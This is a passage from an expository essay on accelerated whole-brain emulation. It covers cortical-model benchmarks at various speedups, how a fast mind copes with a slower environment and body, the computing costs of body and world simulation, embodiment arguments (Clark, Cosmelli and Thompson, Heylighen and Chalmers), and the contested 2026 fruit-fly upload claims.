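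Exact repetition slows a run somewhat, partly because fast processors have to wait for slow ones. The delay depends on how evenly the machine shares out the work. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, calculated the load for a machine with 35,328 threads, or parallel streams of instructions. An average thread handles 2.7 active synapses per step. The busiest handles about 5 to 14 times as many, depending on how the programmers group the neurons, and the others must wait for it. Most simulators make processors wait anyway, so that signals reach their targets in time. A fixed order of addition adds further constraints, because processors must hold early signals until their turn and engineers can no longer regroup the sums freely when they add processors.

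There is also no guarantee that a machine that waits will finish every step on schedule. That would be a serious defect in a robot's controller, which has to keep pace with the physical world. In a fully virtual emulation, s would vary from step to step, but the emulation would follow the same path.

But repeating a run exactly does not make an emulation more faithful to the original person. The random seed selects one of the many histories that the noise allows, and another seed would select a different one that might be equally in character.

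### One patch of cortex at many speeds

Nobody has an emulated person to run at two speeds, so the closest real test uses a model of the cortex beneath one square millimetre of brain surface, which Potjans and Diesmann published in 2014. The model has 77,169 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and about 300 million synapses. Each of its four layers has one population of excitatory neurons and one of inhibitory neurons. The program connects the neurons at random, with probabilities taken from anatomical and physiological data. Simulating one second of activity originally took several minutes. The model has since become a standard benchmark, so many teams have run it on very different machines.

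Van Albada and colleagues ran it on SpiNNaker, whose designers had assumed that Δt and δ would be equal because the machine was supposed to work in real time. The team kept each step at 0.1 ms of brain time but gave the machine 2 ms to calculate it, so s was 0.05. NEST, on a cluster of conventional computers, reached an s of between 0.3 and 0.4. The team compared how often neurons fired, how irregular the intervals between impulses were, and how strongly pairs of neurons fired together. The distributions matched closely in all eight populations. To judge the small remaining differences, the team also ran NEST three times with different seeds. Changing the seed alone made about as much difference as changing the seed and the machine together.

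Rhodes and colleagues then brought SpiNNaker up to s = 1 by dividing the work differently among its cores. This version discards messages when time runs out. In ten seconds of activity with random background input, SpiNNaker handled about 73 million fewer synaptic events than NEST, a loss of 0.76%. With constant background input, the loss was 2.98%. The firing statistics for the version with random input still agreed well with those from NEST. The largest discrepancy, in the firing rates of the inhibitory neurons of layer 5, resembled one that earlier work had found after changing the seed. Two simulations can therefore have similar firing statistics even when tens of millions of individual events differ.

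Conventional computers passed real time soon afterwards. Kurth, Senk and colleagues (2021), in *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density*, ran NEST at about s = 1.5 on a single server and reported values between 1.7 and 1.9 on two. The paper covers speed and energy but does not compare accuracy. A single graphics card later reached 3.7, according to Senk and colleagues, and neuroAIx reached 20. Repeated runs on neuroAIx agree bit for bit, but when its team gave neuroAIx and NEST the same set of connections and simulated 15 minutes of activity, the firing was only statistically equivalent.

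Schöfmann and colleagues set the record of 22.7 with four Graphcore processors, chips designed for machine learning. Their output also passed a statistical comparison with NEST, even when they stored synaptic strengths in 16 bits instead of 32. As is usual in this field, they checked accuracy in separate, untimed runs and did not record impulses in the timed ones. The comparison is therefore more direct evidence for the accuracy of the program than for the accuracy of the record-setting runs.

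| Study | Machine | s | Check on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| van Albada and colleagues | SpiNNaker | 0.05 | Statistics, against NEST |
| van Albada and colleagues | NEST on a cluster | 0.3–0.4 | Statistics, against a more precise version of NEST |
| Rhodes and colleagues | SpiNNaker, new software | 1 | Statistics, against NEST |
| Kurth and colleagues | NEST on one or two servers | 1.5–1.9 | No accuracy comparison |
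| Kauth and colleagues | neuroAIx | 20 | Statistics, against NEST; exact replay |
| Schöfmann and colleagues | Four Graphcore processors | 22.7 | Statistics, against NEST |

The fastest of these machines runs the model more than 450 times as fast as the slowest. The machines also differ in their arithmetic, how they solve the neuron equations and how they handle late signals. No team changed speed alone, so this is not a controlled experiment on speed. But the statistics hardly changed, even though the other differences could also have changed them. This is good evidence that runs of this kind of network at different speeds agree statistically.

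Much higher speeds are possible for smaller or altered networks. The analogue machine BrainScaleS runs a reduced version of the same model at s = 10,000. Larger models are much slower. Senk and colleagues describe a model of 32 visual areas of the macaque brain as still far from real time. In 2018, van Albada and colleagues wrote that supercomputers needed tens of minutes to simulate one second of a network on the scale of a whole brain, which puts s at around 0.001 or below. Some published speedups are not values of s, because they compare one computer with another and not with a living brain. For example, *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) reports a fly-brain model running between about 3 and 350 times as fast on the Loihi 2 chip as in the simulator Brian 2.

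### Memory and the individual brain

Firing statistics are a weak test of whether two runs preserve a particular mind. Senk and colleagues discuss a study in which researchers replaced the individual synaptic strengths in the cortex model with the average for each group, and the measured correlations stayed the same. A theory that describes only the average behaviour of whole populations can also reproduce many of the model's statistics. A simulation could therefore pass the usual comparison without containing any information about individual synapses.

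Replacing the connection strengths with averages loses little in the benchmark, because Potjans and Diesmann drew the strengths at random. In a real brain, where a lifetime of learning has adjusted them, doing so would presumably destroy many memories, and the usual statistics might not show the loss. The early comparisons were also short. Van Albada's and Rhodes's teams each analysed nine seconds of activity, whereas Senk and colleagues now recommend 15 minutes for checking accuracy, because the correlations specific to this model appear only in longer runs.

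The synapses in these tests also do not learn. The effect of a misplaced impulse may soon disappear when synapses are fixed, but it can last when they learn. In many models, a synapse grows stronger if its signal arrives just before the receiving neuron fires and weaker if it arrives just after. Two runs that begin with slightly different firing could therefore end with different connections and different memories. Testing this is becoming more practical, since a subjective day takes only 63 minutes at s = 22.7, although a model with learning would run more slowly on the same machine.

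Agreement in character cannot be tested on the cortex model, because this patch of cortex has no characteristic behavior to compare. According to *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026), the model is a benchmark rather than a complete nervous system taken from an animal. It has no body or surroundings, and its input is either a constant current or random noise.

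With a working emulation of a person, researchers could test agreement in character without replaying the original's life. They could start 100 runs at s = 0.1 and 100 at s = 10 from the same state, each with a different seed, and have the emulated person choose between two jobs. Suppose she takes the first job in 63 of the slow runs and 58 of the fast ones. The gap of five percentage points is smaller than its standard error of about seven, so it would be no evidence that speed matters. If the numbers were 63 and 20, something other than noise would have changed. Runs with matching seeds and a fixed order of calculation would provide a sharper check, since a single differing bit would reveal a fault.

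## When the environment does not speed up with the mind

Unlike the cortex model, an emulated person has surroundings that could fall behind her. If they include the physical world, they cannot all speed up with her brain. A fast emulation that talks to people outside the computer or controls a robot therefore has to cope with both its own speed and the slower speed of the physical world.

### Two speeds

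Let sₘ be the speedup of the mind and sₑ that of its environment, including its body. The equations for the closed loop become

dx/dt = sₘ · f(x, k(e)), de/dt = sₑ · h(e, g(x)).

In the mind's subjective time, τ = sₘt, they read

dx/dτ = f(x, k(e)), de/dτ = (1/r) · h(e, g(x)),

where r = sₘ/sₑ. The separate speeds have dropped out, and only their ratio affects what happens. A mind at s = 10,000 in a virtual world at s = 10 has the same history as a mind at s = 1,000 in a world at natural speed, but gets through it ten times as fast.

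| Situation | sₘ | sₑ | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind and virtual world both fast | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Only the mind fast | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Only the environment fast | 1 | 10,000 | 0.0001 |
| Fast virtual world with a link to the outside | 10,000 | 10,000 inside, 1 outside | 1 inside, 10,000 across the link |

When r = 1, the mind follows its original path. At any other value, the environment changes too slowly or too quickly for the mind, and the path can change, as when the model neuron stopped firing because its leak sped up and its incoming pulses did not. Speeding up only the environment is equivalent to slowing down only the mind, as Hutter points out, since both reduce r.

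A link to the outside combines two values of r. Sandberg and Bostrom consider the environment simulator the most convenient place for such a link, because it can present outside information as objects in the virtual world. Suppose an emulated woman at s = 10,000 emails a colleague in the physical world, who answers an hour later. She waits 417 subjective days. For the first subjective hour, nothing from outside affects her or her world, so she does exactly what she would have done at s = 1. Her history differs from then on, because at s = 1 the answer would have arrived at the end of that hour.

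### Reflection and information

Hutter argues that an agent in a slower environment has more time to think about each observation but receives fewer observations per unit of its own time. Its decisions are better reasoned but less informed. At r = 10,000, someone who follows an hourly news bulletin would have more than a year of their own time to consider each one before the next arrived.

An agent in a faster environment has the opposite problem. It learns more between actions but has less time to make sense of it. Hutter compares this to working with very slow colleagues. If they sped up, you would get more done, and to you it would seem the same as if you had slowed down. He expects both kinds of gain to level off, because a mind with fixed computing power can search through only so much information, and there is probably a limit to what any mind can conclude from a few observations.

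The fast mind receives as much information per hour of outside time as before and has longer to think about it. A doctor at r = 10,000 who examined one scan a minute would have almost a subjective week for each, and might well notice a tumour that she would otherwise have missed. This is a good reason to want a faster doctor, but it also means that her output differs from the original's, so the time-scaling argument does not apply to her.

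A shortage of input can also do harm. Sandberg and Bostrom cite evidence that sensory or motor deprivation produces intellectual and perceptual deficits within a few days. At s = 10,000, a few subjective days pass in less than a minute of real time, so a fast mind that received input only from the physical world could deteriorate within that minute.

### Conversation

Suppose somebody outside the emulation speaks to an emulated woman running at s = 10,000. A pause of 0.2 seconds between two words, which an ordinary listener would hardly notice, lasts 33 minutes for her. A three-second sentence lasts more than eight hours.

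The voice would be too low for her to hear, even as slow speech. If it vibrated 200 times a second, she would receive one vibration every 50 subjective seconds. Human hearing starts at roughly 20 vibrations a second, and even the highest audible note, at about 20,000 vibrations a second, would reach her at only 2. Her own voice would be far too high for people outside to hear, and a sentence that took her three seconds to say would last 0.3 milliseconds for them.

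A program could convert the sounds, or send her each word as text when the speaker finished it, but her output would still change. At natural speed (s = 1), she would hold the start of a sentence in mind until the end and begin forming her answer as she listened. At s = 10,000, she would have hours to guess how the sentence might end, turn to other work, or forget how it began. When she answered, her brain would be in a different state than if she had heard the same words at natural speed.

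### Walking and balance

In movement, the body goes wrong before the brain does. A leg swings most readily at its natural frequency, as a pendulum does. Take a leg with a natural frequency f₀ of 1 Hz, and a brain that pushes it back and forth at frequency f. If damping is negligible, the leg moves

1 / |1 − (f/f₀)²|

times as far as it would under a steady push of the same force. With the brain running ten times too fast, a 1 Hz walking rhythm becomes a 10 Hz rhythm, and the leg moves 1/99 as far, or about 1%. It also moves out of step, swinging back while the brain pushes it forward. The senses then report a leg in the wrong place, and the brain sends out commands that it would never have sent in a normal walk.

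Applying more force would not be practical, because the force needed to sustain the movement grows roughly with the square of the mismatch. A tenfold mismatch requires about 100 times the force, and a 10,000-fold mismatch requires about 100 million times.

A person can keep a rod balanced only if it falls slowly enough for them to react. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) uses the example of an inverted pendulum, a rod balanced on its lower end, whose state can change between a controller's observation and its action. If all the rod's weight is at the top of a one-metre pole, a small tilt can grow by a factor of about 2.7 every 0.32 seconds. If a person takes 0.2 seconds to react, the tilt can grow 1.9-fold, which is easy to correct. If the rod's world ran ten times as fast, the rod would have two seconds of its own time to fall before the person reacted.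 The same tilt could grow about 500-fold, so a rod that started half a degree off vertical would hit the floor before the person reacted.

A faster mind would react sooner, but no sooner than its sensors and motors allow. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* divides the delay into the time needed to observe, to compute and to apply an action. Accelerating the mind shortens only the computing. If a camera takes 30 ms, the mind 200 ms and a motor 50 ms, running the mind at s = 10,000 cuts the total from 280 ms to about 80 ms, and further acceleration could save at most another 0.02 ms.

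### Agents in a world that does not wait

Most research on reinforcement learning, which trains software agents by reward, assumes that the environment does not change while the agent chooses an action. Some recent work drops this assumption. *RT-HCP* (2025) deals with robots whose controllers need several control steps to compute a single action. *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers a neural network with N layers that each take time δ, so the network acts at time t on what it observed at t − Nδ. Connections that skip layers shorten this delay.

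Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Time to Think*, let the agent decide how long to deliberate. Their agent plays real-time versions of Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake with a planner that tries out 32 sequences of moves per frame. More planning yields better moves, but the game continues in the meantime. While the planner works, a fast network supplies reflex actions, each computed in about two milliseconds. Another small network, trained by reward, uses the current state of the game to choose whether to plan for one, two, three or four frames.

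This flexible agent beat every agent that always planned for the same number of frames. In Tetris it scored 45.6, against 27.6 for the best of those agents. The gains in Pac-Man and Snake were about 10%. The best fixed planning time was three frames in Pac-Man and Tetris but one in Snake. In Pac-Man, the flexible agent tended to react at once when a ghost was near and to plan ahead when ghosts were far.

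The team then ran the game on one graphics processor and the planner on another, using three types of processor and game speeds from 8 to 12 frames a second. This varied both terms of the ratio r, though only slightly. At 9 frames a second, the scores stayed close to those from training. On the slowest type of processor, plans began to arrive too late only at the highest game speeds.

These agents are far simpler than a brain, and their planner has a perfect model of the game, but they support Hutter's claim that more thinking per unit of the environment's time leads to better decisions. They also show how closely an agent's behaviour depends on r. On a processor ten times as fast, the same planner could examine 320 sequences per frame and would often choose a different move. Its moves would stay the same only if the game waited for each one, as in chess without a clock, and the player did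 nothing between moves. An emulated chess player would keep thinking during her opponent's turn, so her moves could still depend on her speed.

### A bee at a thousand times natural speed

Physical hardware has already run a fast brain in a closed loop with an equally fast world. BrainScaleS-2, a chip developed at Heidelberg University, contains analogue circuits whose voltages behave like those of neurons but change about 1,000 times as fast. In *Emulating insect brains for neuromorphic navigation*, Schreiber, Wunderlich and colleagues (2024) used a small prototype of the chip to reproduce how a bee finds its way home. After wandering in search of food, a bee can fly straight back to its nest because neurons in its brain keep a running total of the directions and distances it has flown.

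The team built a version of this circuit from 18 of the chip's 32 neurons. A digital processor on the same chip simulated the bee's body, its senses and a flat, empty world. For the first 50 milliseconds, or 50 seconds of bee time, the processor moved the bee at random while the circuit tracked its movement. Two motor neurons then steered the bee for another 150 milliseconds.

In 1,000 flights, the bee always headed in the right direction. It ended up circling a point that missed the nest by an average of 4.9% of the typical outward distance. The team then adjusted the connection strengths by artificial evolution, with 320 generations of 15 bees, and the error fell to 1.0%. These 4,800 flights took 32 minutes instead of the more than 11 days they would have taken at natural speed, so the whole session ran about 500 times faster, not 1,000 times. The flights themselves took only 16 minutes,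 and loading settings and reading out results presumably took up much of the rest.

The simulated world was harder to accelerate than the neurons. The processor had to update the bee and its surroundings every 100 microseconds while sending the neurons impulses as often as every 10 microseconds. A full update took longer than the gap between two impulses, so the team split it into three parts and ran them between impulses. Parts of uneven length could still shift the timing of an impulse slightly. The processor had 4 kilobytes of memory for recording data, enough to store only every second position of the bee. Because there were few neurons, the team had to give the bee a compass with four directions instead of the eight or nine in a real bee's brain.

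A digital emulation could have been paused until its world caught up. Schreiber, Wunderlich and colleagues (2020) note in *Closed-loop experiments on the BrainScaleS-2 architecture* that analogue neurons are much harder to slow down or stop, so the world has to keep pace with them. The 2024 paper therefore concludes that anything an accelerated network interacts with, including its body and environment, must run faster too. The team did not run the chip at natural speed for comparison, so the bee is evidence that a closed loop can work at s = 1,000, but not that it behaves the same way as a slower one. The bee's world is also much simpler than the one a person would need, and the computing power required to simulate a richer world is a separate problem.

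A more recent experiment used the same type of chip in an environment that ran at normal speed. Stradmann, Schemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time processing of analog signals on accelerated neuromorphic hardware*, connected the chip to two microphones 51 mm apart and to a motor that turns a model owl towards a sudden noise, such as a clap. The chip works out the direction from the difference between the sound's arrival times at the two microphones, which is at most 149 microseconds. It produces a result within half a millisecond, or half a second on the chip's own timescale, and after that the owl's movement depends almost entirely on the speed of the motor. The program then ignores new sounds for 200 milliseconds, more than three minutes on the chip's timescale, so that activity in the system can die down.

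Speed helps here because neurons that work in microseconds can easily detect microsecond differences. But the team designed this network for fast neurons and natural sounds, and a human brain accelerated to the same speed would do badly at the task. To locate a sound one degree off centre, a person has to detect a difference of 8.9 microseconds between its arrival times at the two ears. By the formula that Stradmann and colleagues use, the largest possible difference for a human head is about 0.66 milliseconds. At s = 1,000, the 8.9 microseconds become 8.9 subjective milliseconds, over 13 times the largest difference the brain's circuits receive at natural speed. Engineers could redesign those circuits for the new timing, but the result would be a different brain.

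### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is a buffer, a program that records outside signals and plays them back at a speed the mind can follow. For the emulated woman at s = 10,000, it would record a three-second sentence and play it to her in 0.3 milliseconds, and she would hear it as normal speech. But she would still wait more than eight subjective hours while the buffer recorded the next sentence.

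Buffering cannot preserve both the speed and something close to the original output. If engineers leave her running during the wait, her answers will differ from those of someone living in real time, who has only a fraction of a second between sentences, because she may have slept, changed her mind or lost interest. If they pause her instead, she hears each sentence in the same state the previous one left her in, and her answers should be much closer to the original's. However, an hour of conversation then contains only about an hour of subjective time, so her average speedup is about 1.

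Even with pauses, a buffer that waits for whole sentences changes a conversation, because the listener cannot interrupt or nod halfway through. Shorter recordings reduce the problem. With recordings of only 10 milliseconds, the delay would be negligible, and the emulation would in effect run at natural speed in short bursts.

She could also slow down to s = 1 whenever she wanted to talk. Mind and listener would then run at the same speed, and the time-scaling argument would apply again. But in the time a ten-minute chat takes, she could have lived 69 subjective days, and friends in the virtual world who did not slow down would be that much older when she returned. If she spent a tenth of her subjective life talking at s = 1, her overall speedup could never reach 10, whatever her top speed. Hutter imagines fast minds passing information to people outside as fast as those people can absorb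 it, but if the fast society keeps accelerating, he expects intelligent contact to end after a brief period.

A very small body would suit a fast mind better than a large body would, because small limbs move faster. For limbs of the same shape and material, the natural frequency of vibration is inversely proportional to length, so a body that vibrated 1,000 times as fast would be a thousandth of the usual height, or about 1.7 mm. A modest real example is the PlayPen, a robot described in a 2020 paper by Schreiber and colleagues, in which BrainScaleS-2 controls two motors that move a light sensor across a screen. To keep up with neurons running at s = 1,000, the team had to make the moving parts as light, and therefore as simple, as possible.

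Gravity does not scale in the same way. At s = 1,000, an object that fell one millimetre beside the tiny body, equivalent to a metre for a person, would take 14 subjective seconds to land instead of 0.45. Air would also feel thicker, and small objects would stick to the hands. A small body therefore solves one timing problem but gives the brain unfamiliar sensations, which can also change its output. The body would also be too small to carry ordinary objects such as a cup of tea, and a human visitor would still seem to speak just as slowly.

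The remaining option is to stay among digital objects, such as documents, software and other emulations at the same speed. This suits a mathematician better than a nurse, whose patients are in the physical world. But ordinary computers would seem slow to the mathematician. At s = 10,000, a 2 GHz processor performs only 200,000 cycles per subjective second, fewer than the home computers of the early 1980s. She would wait about 28 subjective hours for a calculation that takes ten seconds outside, and more than eight minutes for a web page that arrives in 50 milliseconds. She could look up anything that people had already recorded, but she would have to return to the physical world to answer a question that required a new experiment.

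### Computing fast and communicating slowly

Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, has argued that the speed of communication matters to the nature of intelligence. He observes that computers exchange gigabits per second, whereas people exchange only bits per second, although their brains compute a great deal. People therefore never share most of what they work out. Lawrence believes that people became individually intelligent because they had to model one another and themselves to plan together. If emotional intelligence, for example, is a result of limited communication, reproducing it may require reproducing the limit.

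His argument turns on the ratio between how fast a mind computes, C, and how fast it communicates, B. Suppose that a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the lower end of a range that Hutter cites, and that speech carries 100 bits a second, a figure chosen for illustration. The ratio C/B is then 10¹³ operations for every bit. If only the mind speeds up, it becomes

sC/B = s · (C/B),

which at s = 10,000 is 10¹⁷ operations per bit. By Lawrence's measure, a fast emulation among ordinary people would be 10,000 times as isolated as they are. If slow communication shaped human intelligence, slowing it down this much further could reshape it. The emulated woman would spend hours interpreting each remark, and after one outside week she would have lived 192 years, while the people she knew had barely changed.

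But the ratio changes only for communication with the outside. If her friends are emulations in the same virtual world, B speeds up along with C, and sC/sB is still C/B. Her virtual mouth and ears also keep their usual limits relative to her thoughts, so the emulation reproduces the limited communication that Lawrence considers necessary. She would also begin with the social abilities that evolution and an ordinary upbringing had given her, and these would not vanish when the computer sped up. It is much less certain that they would survive two subjective centuries with nobody else at her speed. Lawrence's argument is therefore a reason to accelerate a whole community of emulations together rather than one person alone.

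## Whether a simulated body is enough

The bee that flew home at s = 1,000 had a very simple simulated body. A human body does far more for its brain than move it around, and critics of emulation often object that no program could replace the body. The objection can rest on any of three claims, which people often merge. The first is that a brain needs input from a body to work normally. The second is that processes in the body do part of the thinking. The third and strongest is that only a living body, which maintains itself, can have a mind. Simulating more of the body can answer the first two claims but not the third.

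### What a brain needs from its body

Sandberg and Bostrom assume that an emulation can behave accurately if it includes the brain and only some parts of the body, an assumption they call brain-centeredness. How much of the body it needs depends on the purpose. An adequate body simulation gives the brain enough of the right information to function and act, while a convincing one feels almost exactly like the original body.

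An emulation could do without a body only briefly. Sandberg and Bostrom, citing a 1966 paper by Zubek and Macneill, report deficits after a few days of sensory or motor deprivation. They therefore treat a body and a world as optional for short tests but important for a human mind that runs for longer. If an engineer started a brain emulator at s = 1,000 and took five minutes to connect the body simulator, the emulated woman would spend about three and a half subjective days without a body.

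A scan of the brain alone would also lose some of what a person has learned. Sandberg and Bostrom cite evidence that neurons in the spinal cord learn, and that the networks that control standing and stepping are flexible. A generic cord might adapt to the emulated brain, but this could take subjective months, like rehabilitation after an injury, and the simulated body would be practically paralysed in the meantime. Scanning the person's own cord would be better, and would add very little to the computation. The cord weighs 2.5% as much as the brain and has about 13.5 million neurons, roughly a ten-thousandth of the brain's number. The retina and the nerve clusters that regulate the internal organs raise a similar problem.

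The brain also depends on the chemistry of the blood, which carries nutrients, hormones, salts and dissolved gases. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that the human body contains 2,000 to 2,500 such small compounds, whose levels mostly change over seconds or longer. A brain model with steps of 0.1 ms could update the blood once every 10,000 steps, so simulating the chemistry should take little computation. It would take more if the model also had to include protein interactions, which may number about 650,000.

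But the chemistry has to speed up with the brain. Suppose adrenaline takes 20 seconds to affect the heart after a fright. If the glands and blood ran at natural speed while the brain ran at s = 1,000, the emulated woman would wait more than five subjective hours for her heart to start pounding. If they also ran at s = 1,000, she would wait the usual 20 subjective seconds.

In the equations of the closed loop, the glands and the blood belong to e, the state of the body and the virtual world, so multiplying h by s speeds them up along with everything else. The spinal cord can go into e or into x, the state of the brain. If the simulated body is only adequate, the emulated woman may walk a little differently from the original, but she will walk that way at every speed. A crude body therefore makes an emulation less faithful to the person without making its output depend on speed.

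### What a body and a world would cost

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much computing power it would take to simulate a body and its surroundings, measured in TFLOPS (trillions of floating-point operations per second). For the body, they started from a simulation of 30 muscles in the upper limb, which took a single processor 240 seconds per frame. The whole body has about 600 muscles, 20 times as many, and they estimated that simulating it would take around 100 TFLOPS. This estimate is rough, since the same figures give about 360 TFLOPS if the simulation runs at 25 frames a second and the processor performs three billion operations a second. Some models needed less computing power, including one with 200 rigid bones and more than 300 possible directions of movement that ran on an ordinary workstation.

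They estimated that a virtual world convincing to all the senses would take several hundred TFLOPS, mostly for vision. An earlier estimate they cited put lifelike moving images at about 520 to 1,040 TFLOPS, but a simulator could avoid much of this computation by calculating fine detail only for the centre of the eye's field of view. Sound in a two-metre cube of a room would take up to 16 TFLOPS. The world would have to be plausible rather than accurate, since people accept changes of up to 20% in an object's length when they aren't paying direct attention to it.

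A spiking model of the human brain, by contrast, would need about 10¹⁸ operations per second, or a million TFLOPS. The table uses 500 TFLOPS for "several hundred".

| Program | TFLOPS at s = 1 | TFLOPS at s = 1,000 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | 100 | 100,000 | 0.01% |
| Virtual world | 500 | 500,000 | 0.05% |
| Brain | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 99.94% |

The shares are the same at both speeds because s multiplies every row. Sandberg and Bostrom note that the worlds of slow emulations likewise need proportionally less computing power. On these figures, removing the body and the world would free only enough computing power to run the brain 0.06% faster. A Los Alamos supercomputer that reached 1,700 TFLOPS in 2008 could have run this body and world at nearly three times natural speed, but the brain at only about a six-hundredth of natural speed.

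The shares of computation that go to the brain, the body and the world depend heavily on the level of detail in the brain model. If tracking only the average activity of groups of neurons were enough, simulating the brain would take about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the body and the world would take more than a third of the total. If the emulation had to include ion channels and membrane currents, the brain would take about 10²² operations per second, and the computation for everything else would be negligible.

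Speed is also limited by how long each update takes, not only by the total arithmetic. Realistic touch may require about 1,000 updates per second, or a million at s = 1,000, and each must finish before the next starts. The processor that simulated the bee had difficulty with a much easier schedule.

### Thinking outside the brain

The philosopher Andy Clark argues that thinking can happen partly in the body, and even in objects outside it. Someone who does long division on paper relies on the written digits much as she might rely on her memory, so on Clark's view the paper can be part of her thinking. Clark looks for dense interaction that serves a cognitive purpose, such as finding something out, and that belongs to a distinct agent. Close interaction alone is not enough, since a sailor and a boat affect each other constantly, as do a brain and a gut, without forming a single cognitive system.

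Research on animals suggests that the body does some of the processing usually attributed to the brain. Cosmelli and Thompson (2010), in *Embodiment or Envatment?*, discuss a model of the muscles that the sea slug *Aplysia* uses to feed. The slug's motor neurons fire irregularly, while its muscles respond slowly and in a way that depends on their recent activity. The muscles therefore help to shape each movement, and the researchers who built the model concluded that a body's computing capacity can rival that of the nervous system controlling it. Another study examined how the auditory cortex of ferrets represents the direction of a sound, which changes as the animals grow up. When infant ferrets heard sounds as if through adult ears, the results suggested that this change comes entirely from the growth of structures such as the ears.

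Cosmelli and Thompson use such findings to examine an old thought experiment. Surgeons remove a person's brain, keep it alive in a vat, and connect it to a supercomputer that sends it the signals it would normally receive. The brain is supposed to have the same experiences as before, so the body seems dispensable. Cosmelli and Thompson ask what the vat would have to supply.

The vat would need to replenish the blood's glucose and adjust the blood flow to each part of the brain as activity there rose and fell, which a simple pump could not do. In a body, the brain helps control glucose by making the adrenal glands release cortisol and adrenaline, which raise its level, and the cortisol in turn acts on the brain. The supercomputer would have to stimulate every fibre of the optic nerve in step with the eye movements the brain was commanding, without disturbing the life support. The vat and the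 brain would then be regulating each other. Cosmelli and Thompson conclude that any working vat would be a substitute body.

This weakens the original story, which is meant to remove the body while leaving everything in the brain unchanged. If the brain's activity cannot stay the same without something that does what the body does, the story doesn't show that the brain alone is sufficient for experience. Cosmelli and Thompson suggest that even the core of the system that produces a subjective self might include processes outside the nervous system.

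The argument gives a good reason to simulate more of the body, but it does not defeat the time-scaling argument, because the derivation does not assume that all thinking takes place in the brain. The derivation combines the brain and everything around it into one state, z, and speeds up the whole. Reclassifying muscles or a sheet of paper as part of the mind rather than the environment does not change the path that z follows. For the same reason, the output is the same whether blood flow is part of thinking or only a cause of it.

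Cosmelli and Thompson doubt that a supercomputer could handle all this complexity merely by sending impulses to the nerve endings, and suggest that the brain would need real senses and muscles. But they are discussing a living brain, which cannot wait for a late signal. Because an emulated brain can wait, a complicated body lowers s without changing what happens. If a sufficiently detailed human body needed as much arithmetic as the brain, the total would double, and a machine that could run the brain alone at s = 10,000 would reach only 5,000.

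Modellers would still have to decide what they can safely leave out. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, suggest that some processes, such as the local regulation of oxygenated blood, might affect behaviour in ways that are very hard to detect without special tests. Some people might even prefer not to depend on a limited supply of oxygen. An emulated woman without that dependence would never feel dizzy when she stood up too fast, so she would differ slightly from her original at both s = 1 and s = 1,000.

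### Heylighen's objection and Chalmers's reply

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen makes an argument of this kind against Chalmers in *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012). He thinks intelligence could not arise in a closed system because it depends on a constant, rich exchange between an agent's senses, its movements and the outside world. He expects superhuman intelligence to appear only as a network of people, computers and other technologies, which he calls the Global Brain.

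Chalmers answers in his reply to commentators, published the same year, that if intelligence needs a body and a culture, engineers can give an artificial system a robot body and place it among other intelligent systems. Or they can emulate the brain together with its physical and cultural surroundings, which would take more computing power. He allows an extra century for embodiment and interaction with the environment, though he admits that such estimates are not science. Heylighen also suggests that a machine without values would eventually stop improving. Chalmers replies that Heylighen's only reason is that values need a rich environment, which a machine could have.

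Either a robot body or a simulated world is enough for Chalmers's purposes, but an accelerated mind needs the simulated world because a robot's body cannot keep up with it. This lacks part of what Heylighen asks for, because a closed virtual world contains only what its programmers and inhabitants put into it or what its rules produce.

However, Heylighen's argument is about how intelligence arises, and an emulated adult's brain would already have developed in a body in the physical world. Over subjective centuries, she might learn less in a closed simulated world than she would have in the physical one, but she would learn the same things at every speed.

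### Flies with virtual bodies

Researchers have begun to connect models of real brains to virtual bodies, and most of the recent work uses the fruit fly. In March 2026, Eon Systems, a neurotechnology company in San Francisco, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* describes a model with about 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, based on the fly-brain model that Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. Eon used very simple model neurons, connected according to a real fly's wiring diagram, and took the virtual body from NeuroMechFly v2, a simulator from a team in Lausanne. In Eon's video, the fly stretches its legs, rubs its front feet together and drinks from a bowl.

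The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* contrasts this approach with earlier projects, which either modelled much smaller nervous systems, such as the worm's 302 neurons, or relied on machine learning instead of brain data. For example, a 2025 DeepMind model used reinforcement learning rather than a wiring diagram to control a simulated fly's body.

Eon's wiring diagram covers the fly's brain but not its nerve cord, the counterpart of the spinal cord, which contains the neurons that drive the legs. Something other than the mapped wiring therefore had to turn the brain's signals into leg movements. The 95% accuracy that Futurism mentions comes from the 2024 brain model, before it had this body. That figure is consistent with the proboscis experiment, in which the model was right about 101 of 106 types of neuron, but the experiment did not test whether a virtual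 fly would walk or groom itself like a real one.

Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, claimed a "behavioural accuracy" of 91% for the virtual fly, but some neuroscientists were unconvinced. According to Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d'une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026), the company's evidence consisted of a blog post and some social media posts. Shahab Bakhtiari, of the University of Montreal, thought the blog post was not enough to support the claims. Alexander Bates, a neurobiologist at Harvard, had expected a detailed account of the whole method.

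Two weeks after Eon's announcement, another group showed how little a moving body can reveal about the brain that controls it. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes a neural network, based on the wiring of a nematode worm, which has no legs, that can control the body of a virtual six-legged fly. The researchers warn about deep learning, in which a program adjusts a network's many parameters until it performs a task. This process can produce a network that moves a body well even when its wiring comes from the wrong animal.

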